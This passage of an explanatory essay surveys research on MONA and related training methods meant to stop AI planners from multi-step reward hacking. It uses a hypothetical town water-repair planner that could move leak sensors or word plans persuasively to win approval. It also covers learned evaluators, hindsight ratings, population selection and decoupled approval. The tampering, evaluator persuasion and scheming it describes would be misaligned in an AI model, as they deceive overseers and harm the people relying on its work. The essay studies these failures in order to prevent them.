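Ordinary training on the total favors moving the sensors, even though the evaluator likes that plan least. MONA favors the persuasive plan because it gives the first-year plan credit only for its own approval. The persuasive plan is better for the town than losing its leak sensors, but worth less than half as much as the sound repair. MONA removes the incentive to tamper in the first year to score well in the second, but it relies on the evaluator to work out which repair is better.

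The same reasoning applies to other schemes that span several plans. One commenter on Drexler's essay worried that parts of an open agency would compete for larger budgets. A planner trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could learn to ask for a large budget now because the extra money would help its later plans score well. Under MONA, the planner gets reward for the request only if the evaluator thinks the money is worth spending.

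When a whole plan counts as one step, MONA relies entirely on the evaluator to catch a scheme that fits inside it. Farquhar and colleagues define multi-step reward hacking as a strategy that depends on at least two steps, none of which would earn the high total reward by itself. Whether a scheme meets this definition therefore depends on where the developers draw the boundaries between steps. For example, a long repair plan could move the sensors in one chapter and schedule the final leak count in another. If the evaluator approves the plan as a whole, training rewards both chapters together.

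Large steps also make the immediate reward r^I harder to handle. MONA allows this reward to come from the environment, and in the programming experiment it came from running the model's code. If a step is a whole repair plan, a sensor reading taken when the crews finish could count as that step's immediate reward. In the second year of the example, this would again reward the planner for proposing to move the sensors. A town that wants to train on foresight alone must therefore leave sensor readings out of both r^I and r^A.

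MONA restricts only which scores count toward each plan, so the open agency can still monitor results and revise its plans. Both the planner and the evaluator can read reports on finished streets before they turn to the next plan.

### How large should a step be?

Farquhar and colleagues treat a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could react to. They advise developers to make each step as large as the evaluator can judge accurately, but safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm by itself. The second condition might require quite short steps for a very capable planner, though the researchers don't know how short.

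The town could ask for approval one change at a time. "Replace the main under Mill Street" would get one score and "move sensor 14 to the pumping station" another. An engineer who might overlook the sensor in a long document would probably notice it in a separate proposal. The planner could disguise the move by first proposing to remove the sensor for calibration and later to reinstall it elsewhere. But under MONA, the planner would get no reward on the first proposal for making the second possible, so training wouldn't encourage it to set up the trick.

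One drawback of smaller steps is that the evaluator has to understand how each one serves the whole project. Discussing agents that operate computers, Shah suggested grouping perhaps a hundred actions into a step if each action is a single click. Shah would also let the evaluator see the immediate effect of an action, such as the page that opens after a click, because this seems safe and prevents silly mistakes.

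That exception makes sense for clicks but not for whole plans. The immediate effect of a repair plan is a finished repair, with the sensors wherever the plan put them. An evaluator who sees the repair before scoring the plan is judging in hindsight, and a planner could gain approval by making the repair look better than it is.

Developers can also keep the steps small and lengthen the horizon. Leaving out the discount for later rewards, a planner with an M-step horizon maximizes roughly

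$$\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} r^I_{i+k} \;+\; r^A$$

The planner gets credit for the immediate rewards of the next M steps and for the evaluator's estimate of everything after that. With M = 1 this is MONA, and when M covers the whole job it is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two-year example, a horizon of two plans would be enough to make moving the sensors the best choice again.

A five-step horizon doesn't rule out all schemes longer than five steps. The planner's action in step five depends on rewards further ahead, and that action affects what is worth doing in step one. Farquhar and colleagues expect the effect to be milder than that of ordinary training but hard to predict. In a version of Camera Dropbox where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons remained safe when the cheat took more work. A developer can't rely on this, because nobody knows in advance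 how many steps the shortest cheat will take.

### What does withholding results cost?

Byrnes thought that this kind of training could severely limit what an AI can do, perhaps so much that a powerful AI couldn't do anything significant. The AI would aim only to make its next proposal look good to the auditor, whether or not the project succeeds, so only the auditor's ability to recognize useful work would push the AI toward it. Byrnes was picturing AI that learns by trial and error, somewhat as a human brain does, and warned that the conclusion might not apply to language models.

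One objection is that the auditor needs context to judge a proposal. Suppose an AI designing an airplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. To judge whether this is a good idea, the auditor needs to know a lot about the design so far, perhaps almost as much as the AI does. Recognizing that the question is reasonable isn't enough, because there may be thousands of reasonable-looking questions that wouldn't help. The AI will prefer the useful one only if the auditor scores it above all the others.

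The MONA researchers expect evaluators to have more help than this suggests. An evaluator can read everything that has happened so far and listen to the AI's explanation. Since the scores are for training, a team could spend weeks researching a single one. Evaluators can also correct some mistakes later. If an agent is booking a restaurant table and the evaluator carelessly approves a click on the menu, they can notice at the next step and approve going back. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

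Two other considerations weaken the objection for planners in an open agency. A language model already tends to write sensible plans before this training begins, so the evaluator doesn't have to pick out every good idea from random ones. The open agency model also requires plans that somebody else can carry out, so much of the missing context should already be in the plan. However, Farquhar and colleagues note that letting an agent argue for its action can make single-step reward hacking more likely, and a written plan consists largely of such argument.

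Information-gathering is a harder problem. Byrnes imagined an AI that proposes to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about one of the rules. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is really unsure, only whether the auditor would be. Training therefore rewards purchases that look informative to the auditor, which may not be the ones the AI needs.

In the town, the planner might want to dig test pits at three junctions. If it can point to odd pressure readings there, the evaluator can check them. But if it has picked up a pattern it can't put into words, the pits will look like a waste of money to the evaluator. The simplest way to find out whether such pits are worth digging is to look at what earlier ones revealed and reward the planner accordingly, but MONA forbids that.

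Byrnes's remaining objection is that the AI won't learn to do anything that works for reasons people can't follow. The standard example is move 37 of the second game that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn, but they consider this an acceptable tradeoff when the reward might be faulty. Winning at Go is exactly defined, so a baffling move that wins must be good, whereas a baffling repair plan that produces excellent readings might be brilliant or might only have made the sensors inaccurate. Farquhar and colleagues also expect that an agent trained with MONA could still surpass people by working faster and on a larger scale, or by finding new strategies and explaining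 them.

An evaluator that can reject plans already causes some of this loss, because it will often reject a plan it can't follow, however the developers trained the planner. Withholding results adds to the loss mainly because the planner doesn't learn which of the approvable plans work best.

In the water example, training on results behind the approval gate reached an average true value of 0.66 when the engineer rejected nine in ten plans that move the sensors. With the same engineer, five rounds of training on foresight approval alone reach only 0.35, because the planner still drifts toward the persuasive plan. If the evaluator could predict perfectly and approved each plan with a probability equal to its true value, foresight alone would reach 0.69. The loss from training on foresight alone therefore depends almost entirely on how well the evaluator can tell a good repair from a convincing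 one. Experts judging research ideas have so far made this kind of distinction no better than chance.

MONA reduces performance less than it seems to. A planner trained with MONA will usually score lower on the training measure than one that optimizes it directly, as the programming model did even though it wrote better programs. If the town compared its two-year planners by their sensor readings, it would see 0.95 for ordinary training and 0.3 for MONA, and would probably abandon MONA. The true values are 0.1 and 0.3, but the town would have to inspect the pipes to find that out.

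Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the AI systems of 2025. They thought developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking before it did serious harm, and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor tends to preserve the failures the monitor misses.

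That advice depends on people noticing when something has gone wrong. Epoch AI's researchers could still do so in 2026, when they found the repeated training runs by reading the agents' transcripts. MONA is meant for a time when reading transcripts no longer reveals such problems, and developers would need practice with MONA before then. The evidence is still limited. Soon after publication, Shah said that the core team had moved on to other work and that he hoped others would try more realistic tasks, but Heath's later test used the same small grid.

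For now, a developer who wants to train on foresight needs evaluators who predict better than the experts in those studies. The obvious way to improve the evaluators' predictions is to show them how earlier plans turned out, but then results would again influence the planner's training, through the evaluators.

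## Can results reach the planner indirectly, through the evaluator or through model selection?

Suppose the town keeps sensor readings out of the planner's reward but uses them to improve its evaluator. After each job, the developers record the plan and the reading that followed, and they periodically retrain the evaluator to predict readings from plans. The planner still gets its score before anyone digs. Yet with enough data, training will favor the same plans as it would if the developers rewarded the planner directly for the readings.

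### An evaluator fitted to results

Let r be the reading after one execution of plan p, R(p) the average reading for that plan, and f(p) the evaluator's score. Developers typically choose f to make its average squared error as small as possible. That error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(p)-r)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(p)-R(p))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid p)\big]$$

The last term is luck, such as how wet the month was, and no choice of f can reduce it. The other term is zero only when f(p) = R(p), so the evaluator approaches R(p) if it is flexible enough and sees enough executions of every plan. Using this score in the planner's update gives

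$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(p)\,\nabla\log\pi(p)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[R(p)\,\nabla\log\pi(p)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(p)\big]$$

On average, the readings themselves would produce the same update. Reinforcement learning researchers call this arrangement actor–critic. A critic learns from experience to predict reward, and an actor, the policy, trains on the critic's predictions. In the town, the evaluator has become the critic and the planner the actor. Developers like critics because a prediction is less noisy than a single result.

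The three plans now have approval scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.95. If the planner again starts with equal shares and each round works perfectly, this happens:

| Plan | Learned approval | Share after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound repair | 0.7 | 35.9% | 27.9% | 17.8% |
| Persuasive but weak plan | 0.3 | 15.4% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Plan that moves the leak sensors | 0.95 | 48.7% | 69.9% | 81.9% |

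The average true value falls from 0.37 to 0.21. It fell only to 0.31 when the planner trained on readings and the original evaluator decided which plans went ahead, because that evaluator rejected the sensor plan half the time. Fitting the evaluator to readings removes that check. If the town also rewards the planner based on readings and lets the new evaluator decide which plans go ahead, the sensor plan's high reading raises both its chance of approval and its reward, and the plan reaches 95% of proposals after five rounds.

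A strict engineer doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose the engineer rejected nine in ten sensor plans while the developers were collecting data. The data then contains fewer sensor plans, but their average reading is still 0.95, so the evaluator learns to approve them. If the developers also record each rejected plan with a result of 0, the evaluator instead learns the chance of approval times the average reading. This is 0.095 for the sensor plan, which preserves the engineer's judgment.

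The evaluator also can't learn what a kind of plan achieves if nobody has ever carried one out. If the town trains it once, on old repairs by human engineers who never moved a sensor, its prediction of the sensor plan's score will be a guess. Tong and colleagues trained a judge of this kind to predict citations, using papers that its planner had not influenced. Such an evaluator can be wrong about new plans, but a planner can't raise its own scores by changing what the sensors record. Retraining the evaluator on the planner's own results removes that protection.

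The mathematics behind MONA shows the same thing over longer jobs. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can improve on an expert if approval equals the expert's future reward. Their proof treats training as one step of policy improvement, a standard procedure in reinforcement learning. If the developers repeatedly refit approval to the improved planner's results and train again, they are doing policy iteration. In small problems with exact estimates, policy iteration ends at the best policy for the measured reward, which is also the target of ordinary reinforcement learning.

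### Six ways to construct approval

MONA's rule is that approval must not depend on observing what an action led to. When an evaluator is trained on old readings, the results of one batch of plans affect the scores of the next, so a developer has to apply the rule to the whole history of training to achieve its purpose. Within a single job, the evaluator seems to obey the rule because it scores each new plan before execution. The causal diagram behind MONA's main theorem also covers only one job, and it has no arrow from the plan's consequences to its approval.

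Farquhar and colleagues treat dependence on outcomes as a matter of degree. They describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the evaluator gets the score | What this might mean for the town |
|---|---|
| Predicts how it would finish the job itself, and whether the step would help | An engineer approves a trench that fits the repair the engineer would make |
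| Predicts how useful the step will be if the planner continues the job | An engineer approves a trench when the reason for it makes sense, even without a complete repair in mind |
| Asks a more powerful predictor | Traders in a prediction market bet on the outcome |
| Finishes the job itself, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward it gets | An engineer completes the repair in a model of the network |
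| Has the AI finish the job in a simulator | The planner completes the repair in the model |
| Has the AI finish the job for real, and calculates the score as reinforcement learning would | The town waits for the sensor readings |

An evaluator that approves only steps that fit how it would finish the task itself will reject many good ideas. Judging a plan is usually easier than producing one, so Farquhar and colleagues expect that having the evaluator predict a step's usefulness will often be the right choice. Their main experiments used approval based on such predictions.

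Prediction markets need more care because traders earn money by predicting the reward correctly. A trader who notices that a plan moves the leak sensors should bet on an excellent reading, and has no reason to warn anyone. An evaluator trained to predict readings has the same problem. The town could ask the market about something the plan can't easily fake, such as what an inspector would find after digging up the pipe, but someone would have to dig up some pipes to settle the bets.

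An evaluator that finishes the job itself is protected from tricks that it would never complete. But the planner can still do the first half of a trick and nudge the evaluator into doing the rest. If the AI finishes the job in a perfect simulator, its incentives are similar to those in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect simulator can be safer, because training can't reward the AI for exploiting anything the simulator leaves out. For the town, a simulator could be better than reality if it calculated leaks from the simulated pipes and ignored the sensors.

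### When approval comes from a trial run

Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the less safe constructions in their loan experiment. A model first summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned an attribute the decision wasn't supposed to depend on. The researchers built the data so that this attribute always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With approval from a model that rated the summaries, MONA produced decisions that didn't depend on the attribute.

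They then replaced the rating with a trial run. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary's approval was the reward for that decision. Training was still myopic and the frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate, but the unwanted behavior quickly came back. The summaries began to influence the frozen model differently depending on the attribute, and changing only that attribute in an application changed the decision.

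A related test measured how much the scheme learned in ordinary training relied on cooperation between the two steps. The researchers gave the trained model's summaries to a frozen model and compared the two models' decisions. Early in training, the frozen model did nearly as well, so the summaries worked through the way any such model would read them. Later the trained model did much better, which suggests that it had learned a convention shared between the two steps.

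Methods for training mathematics models had already used trial runs to score individual steps. Math-Shepherd (2024) has a model finish a solution several times from a given step, and scores the step by how often it reaches the known answer. Each step gets its own score, as in process supervision, but the score estimates the chance of a correct final result. Farquhar and colleagues list Math-Shepherd among the methods that MONA's rule excludes. In mathematics this may do little harm, since the solver can't change the answer key. But if the town scored each paragraph of a repair plan by how often simulated repairs ended with good sensor readings, the paragraph about moving the sensors could easily score best.

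### A small test of a learned evaluator

In the March 2026 extension of MONA's grid experiment, Heath replaced exact approval with a learned model. For comparison, in data the MONA team had released, the agent cheated in 91.5% of games after ordinary training and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After MONA training with ideal approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of games.

Heath's learned evaluator used two simple classifiers trained on sampled moments from games. One predicted the chance that the agent would behave as intended, and the other predicted the chance that it would cheat. The approval score was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

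Training was too short to show that the agent gave up some ability in exchange for safety. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps and the longest runs lasted 3,072, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most settings got a single run. An agent that has barely learned to push a box can't use one to block a camera, so the lack of cheating is little evidence of what would happen with longer training. Heath makes the same point, and suggests that the evaluator may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

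Even success at a larger scale would be only partly reassuring, because Heath's classifiers learned from examples that distinguished cheating from intended behavior. The town's records contain no such labels, since the sensor plan is filed as an excellent repair. To test the town's problem, researchers would have to train the evaluator on the faulty score alone, then check separately whether the agent cheats.

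### Should the evaluator wait and see?

If evaluators are so poor at predicting results, they could look at the results before they approve anything. Shah suggested a version of this in the 2020 debate with Ngo about myopic training. The evaluator could watch a complete attempt, then approve or disapprove of each action separately. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and acknowledged its advantages. If an agent sends an email, for instance, a semi-myopic evaluator can wait for the reply before judging whether the email was good, whereas a myopic evaluator has to judge it immediately.

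But Ngo pointed out that waiting gives up much of the protection. Suppose an agent's first ten actions mislead the evaluator into believing the resulting situation is wonderful. Looking back, the evaluator approves of all ten, and training reinforces them just as it would have if the agent had received one large reward at the end. The evaluator has done the credit assignment in place of the learning algorithm. Shah agreed that someone worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should evaluate the agent before it takes that many.

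The best experimental case for hindsight is *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied chatbots that advise customers, mainly on shopping. The chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Customers got a utility of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best deal gave 1.

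One group of chatbots trained on ratings given right after the conversation. The other group trained on ratings given after a language model had simulated what followed the purchase, such as the customer discovering that a television lacked the required resolution. In the main experiments, the same language model also played the customers and evaluators. One small chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned nearly perfect satisfaction, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. Training it with simulated hindsight instead lowered satisfaction and raised average utility to +0.18. When a customer wanted an 8K television and none of the three had that resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said two did.

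Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to talk to chatbots of both kinds:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is strong evidence that hindsight helps against persuasion. People liked both chatbots about equally at first, so nobody relying on immediate ratings would have noticed the difference. The study also gives a theoretical reason to expect the benefit to grow as evaluators see more of what follows. If they see the next N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

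$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where the r's are the largest and smallest possible rewards for one step and γ is the weight on the future. With γ = 0.9, the evaluators would need to see 43 steps before this limit fell below a tenth of the range of a single reward. The formula covers only the part of the future that they don't see. It assumes that what they do see is accurate.

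That assumption holds in the shopping experiment because nothing the chatbot writes can change a television's resolution. The experiment has a counterpart to the water example's persuasive plan but not to its sensor plan. Hindsight based on sensor readings would give the town's plans scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.95, the same scores the learned evaluator gives. If evaluators instead saw the true condition of the pipes, the scores would be 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and after five rounds the sound repair would make up almost 99% of proposals.

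Liang and colleagues also argue that the simulator needn't be accurate, because its mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot says and so give the chatbot no incentive to distort anything. When they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the chatbot's own small model, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. The argument works for shopping because the simulator has to know which product the customer bought but doesn't have to read the sales talk. It doesn't carry over easily to planners, because a simulator has to read the repair plan to simulate the repair. The planner is learning to write that plan, so it can gain by wording the plan to suit the simulator's mistakes.

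Farquhar and colleagues replied that hindsight addresses single-step reward hacking, such as flattery within one answer, but not the multi-step kind. They cited their trial runs with the frozen model as an example. For very capable future systems, they think it is safer to use foresight approval and give evaluators better tools for catching single-step tricks. The two experiments are consistent, because hindsight worked where the AI couldn't influence the outcome and persuasion was the danger, and failed where the AI could shape the process that produced the outcome. A repair plan can involve both dangers, and the frozen-model result shows that an AI can shape that process without tampering with any hardware.

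### Choosing a planner by its results

Even if every training signal is free of results, results can still influence the planner when developers use them to decide which planner to keep. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed how this can undo myopic training. They used population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, a program measures the learners' performance and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their weights. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

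Their simplest test with rewards is a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds half a point to its score now but subtracts a full point in the next round, so constant defection averages −0.5 per round and constant cooperation averages 0. Cooperation is the unwanted behavior here, because it stands for anything a learner does now to make its future scores easier to earn, such as moving a sensor. A learner that gets credit only for the current round should defect.

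Learners that trained alone with a policy gradient almost always defected, but learners in large populations with regular copying often cooperated. No individual update rewarded cooperation, but learners that happened to have cooperated were in a better position when the program measured them, so the program copied them. Larger populations and more frequent copying made cooperation more common.

It happened even when the program measured and copied after every round. Krueger and colleagues think this is partly because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is now collecting the benefit. The same correlation also produced cooperation in a different algorithm, Q-learning, with no copying. Although it was set to ignore future rewards, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was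 mostly receiving the rewards of past cooperation.

This matters for MONA too. Even if a town credits each plan only with its own approval, good readings from earlier plans may make the evaluator more generous. A planner that moved the sensors last year would then get higher approval for whatever it proposes this year. Training could associate those high scores with the kind of planner that moves sensors, even though no plan is credited with later results.

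Selection can also reproduce the earlier calculation exactly. Suppose the town has a large population of planners, with a third committed to each plan. If the developers copy planners in proportion to their average sensor readings, the shares change just as they do in the table of learned approvals. After five rounds, 82% of the planners move the sensors, even though nobody has calculated a gradient from a reading.

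Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so that any improvement a learner makes to its surroundings benefits the next learner to arrive. In their simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of learners trained alone, although with ten learners and copying after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The town could similarly rotate planners among districts each year. A planner that moved sensors in the first year would leave the good readings to its successor. But rotation can't help if the developers judge the plan by a reading taken before the planner moves on.

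The remedy, context swapping, also did not work well in the most realistic of their experiments, a simulated news service. The service could raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better, or by changing its readers until their clicks were easier to predict. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but also made the readers' interests drift faster and further. Because the simulation made some drift inevitable, it shows how selection can speed up drift, but not how large the effect would be in a real service.

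Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) study a more current form of selection in *Where Should Learning Live?*, in which a deployed system keeps choosing between ready-made prompts and small sets of added weights based on feedback. Earlier choices can change the environment that later ones inherit. To separate a candidate's quality from the effects of switching, they judge it by the history it would have produced had it been in use throughout. This is fair if the feedback is trustworthy, but otherwise it gives a planner full credit for every sensor it would have moved, which is the credit that context swapping tries to remove.

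Most developers train a few planners and keep the best, which is a much weaker kind of selection than breeding populations of them. Choosing one planner out of sixteen conveys at most four bits of information about results, while training can draw on thousands of scores. A single choice can't create a trick that no candidate has learned, though it can pick out the one candidate that has learned it.

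*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) gives an example of this, in which hypothetical developers know about one kind of reward hack but not another. They rank models by their visible score minus twice the rate of hacks they can detect. Among the models trained with more standard methods, the top-ranked one hacked in 28% of its attempts, counting both detectable and undetectable hacks.

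Selection can also help a developer if the test measures something that training didn't target. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with two ways of finding a French speaker. If you ask passers-by to translate a phrase they haven't seen, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If you put up a poster offering a million pounds for saying that phrase, the first person to walk past will look up the translation. Training against a test is like putting up the poster, while using the test only to choose between finished models is more like asking passers-by.

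The post also concedes that a weak test may not be enough. If only 1% of candidate models are aligned, and these are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes still has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still use to measure alignment. For the town, this favors keeping something like pipe inspections out of training altogether, because sensor readings can't serve as a test for choosing between planners if one of them has learned to manipulate those readings.

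### Adding up approvals over several plans

An evaluator's forecasts, like results, can distort a long series of plans. Even if the forecast for every plan is accurate, adding the scores together in training can mislead the planner, because each forecast already includes what the evaluator expects to happen later.

Suppose the evaluator scores each year's plan by how much benefit it predicts will follow. A survey of the water mains scores 0.8, because a proper repair is then only one step away. The repair scores 0.9. Routine maintenance after the repair scores 0.3, because there is little left to gain. Over ten years, a survey followed by a repair and eight years of maintenance adds up to 4.1. Ten surveys with no repair add up to 8.0.

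*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyzes this failure using an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, where it gets no reward. To reach the goal state, which gives a large reward M, it has to pass through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point at every step and can stay as long as it likes. After reaching the goal, it returns to the common state.

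Suppose that M is 1,000 and that each visit to the common state lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps heading for the goal earns about 9.8 points per step. If the developers give the intermediate state a reward of 50 because it leads to the goal, that agent's score rises to about 10.3 per step, but an agent that stays in the intermediate state scores 50 per step. By the true score, the second agent earns −1 per step, the worst average possible.

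The general definition measures how far a reward r̂ has drifted from the true reward r toward the value V, the total future benefit expected from a situation. Apart from shifting and rescaling, the faulty reward is

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V$$

where β is between 0 and 1. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even a small β leads to the worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the wait between visits is long enough. They expect similar trouble wherever the goal is hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding situation is easy to stay in. Water repairs fit that description, since a town can't replace the same main every year but can always commission another survey.

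People's preferences can cause this even if nobody designs the reward that way. The standard method of learning a reward from comparisons assumes that people judge only what has happened so far. If they also consider where each option leads, the method treats their forecasts as rewards. Marklund and colleagues show that when people compare single steps from the same situation, the method can recover V and nothing else, which is the case β = 1. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder, a necessary step toward reaching a key, then stayed at the top indefinitely. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe a possible correction that models each choice as reward so far plus expected future value, and learns the two separately. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating them perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example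 a small remaining error is enough to cause the problem.

MONA avoids this failure when it credits each plan only with its own approval. After the first survey, the repair scores 0.9 and another survey scores 0.8, so the planner proposes the repair. The failure can occur when a developer lengthens the horizon and sums the approvals at each step. MONA's formula for longer horizons sums the immediate rewards of several steps but adds only one approval, at the end. Heath instead sums the approvals at every step within the horizon. The two formulas agree when the horizon is one step, but with four steps Heath's version can count the same expected benefit four times.

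A developer who needs to add up approvals can ask the evaluator to score the improvement in the town's prospects instead of the prospects themselves. Over a series of plans, the intermediate terms then cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]=V(s_T)-V(s_0)$$

A second survey that reveals nothing new scores 0 because it leaves the prospects unchanged. For a single plan, the developer's choice of score makes no difference, because the prospects beforehand are the same whatever the planner proposes.

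Scoring improvements is closely related to using the "advantage", which compares an action with the best one available. An exact advantage can replace the true reward without changing which policy is best. But Marklund and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. An evaluator who slightly overrates each new survey could still lead the planner to keep proposing surveys.

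## Can results be used without rewarding the planner for producing them?

After a repair, the town knows things about the plan that it could not have learned from any forecast, and ignoring them would be wasteful. The danger is in rewarding the planner for the results. Researchers have proposed several ways to use results while removing at least part of the planner's incentive to shape them.

### Correcting the score for persuasion

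A planner behind an approval gate gets no reward for a rejected plan, so training on results also teaches it to get plans approved. Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which has the same title as the earlier talk, discusses this problem for AI advisers. Optimizing an adviser for good results favors one that manipulates its clients' decisions. Drexler proposes optimizing instead for results conditioned on what the client does. The adviser then does well if its advice works when clients follow it, and gains nothing by getting them to follow it.

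The town can approximate this by dividing each executed plan's sensor reading by the plan's approval probability. Rejected plans still earn 0. On average, plan p then earns

$$A(p)\cdot\frac{R(p)}{A(p)}+\big(1-A(p)\big)\cdot 0 \;=\; R(p)$$

so approval drops out. In the earlier example, calling the sensor move a "monitoring upgrade" raised its approval from 0.1 to 0.5 and its average reward fivefold. With the correction, the plain description earns 9.5 when the evaluator approves it and the euphemism earns 1.9, but both average 0.95. Leaving rejected plans out of the data wouldn't achieve this. Crews would still carry out the better-received description more often, so training would reinforce it more often.

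The correction also cancels the evaluator's veto, because the formula treats rejections for bad writing and bad engineering alike. The three plans now receive 0.7, 0.3 and 0.95, the same scores an evaluator fitted to sensor readings would give them. After five rounds, the sensor-moving plan again makes up 82% of proposals. This happens even if an engineer rejects nine in ten such plans, because the tenth receives 9.5, which keeps the average at 0.95.

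The correction fails for a plan that the evaluator never approves. Nobody carries it out, so it earns 0 however well it would have done. This penalizes a sound plan that the evaluator always misjudges, but it also means that an absolute ban still works. If the town never allows a plan to touch the sensors, the sound repair reaches almost 99% of proposals. The ban has to be absolute because if even one sensor plan in a thousand is approved, that plan earns 950, and the average for sensor plans returns to 0.95.

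Rewards that large would make training erratic, so developers would probably cap the multiplier. With a cap of 5, the sensor plan has a lower expected reward than the sound repair once the sensor plan's approval probability drops below about 0.15, compared with 0.44 under the uncorrected gate. But the cap also restores the planner's incentive to persuade for any plan with an approval probability below 0.2.

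The town also has to know the approval probability of each plan as written. The evaluator could state a probability and then draw lots, but few councils would decide on a water main by lottery. A model could predict the probability instead. But if the evaluator approves a plan half the time and the model predicts a quarter, the plan earns twice what it should, so the planner would gain by finding wording that persuades the evaluator more often than the model predicts.

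Drexler's planners can offer several options with projected costs, benefits and risks, instead of pushing for one plan, and leave the trade-offs to people. In the 2018 talk, Drexler imagined a military commander asking for plans that make different trade-offs between the effect on enemy forces, civilian deaths and international opinion. The town's list might show leaks, cost and weeks of closed streets for each option. That would make it harder for good writing to hide the sound repair's advantages, but if the leak figures were predicted sensor readings, the sensor plan would look excellent.

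The 2019 report also warns that competition may favor AI systems that produce perversely appealing messages. Drexler compares such messages to news that spreads whether or not it is true, and food that stimulates appetite whether or not it is healthy. A company selling planners earns more if clients accept the planners' advice, so it may keep the most persuasive model even if no training update rewarded persuasion.

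### Approving one plan while carrying out another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of an agent that can corrupt its own feedback. In its method, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, and the evaluator scores the other. Training then makes the scored action more or less likely. Under this method, the town's planner would write two plans for each request. Crews would carry out the first, and the evaluator would score the second, which no one would carry out.

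By the time the evaluator gives the score, the executed plan may already have corrupted it. Let A(k) be the honest approval of the paper plan k, and let c be whatever the executed plan added to the recorded score. Because the planner drew the two plans independently, the expected update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[A(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

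The final factor is zero, so only honest approval is left in the expected update. This is also why subtracting an average from every score doesn't change the expected update.

Suppose good sensor readings make the town's evaluator more generous, so carrying out the sensor plan adds 0.5 to the next score. If the evaluator scores the plan the crews just carried out, the sensor plan gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 and beats the persuasive plan's 0.9. If the evaluator scores a separately drawn plan, and each plan is equally likely to be carried out, every plan gains the same 0.17 on average. The sensor plan then stays last and the persuasive plan wins, as in ordinary approval training.

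Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so the agent could change it by pushing or throwing the blocks. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then stand on a sensor that unlocked a door to an apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

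| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

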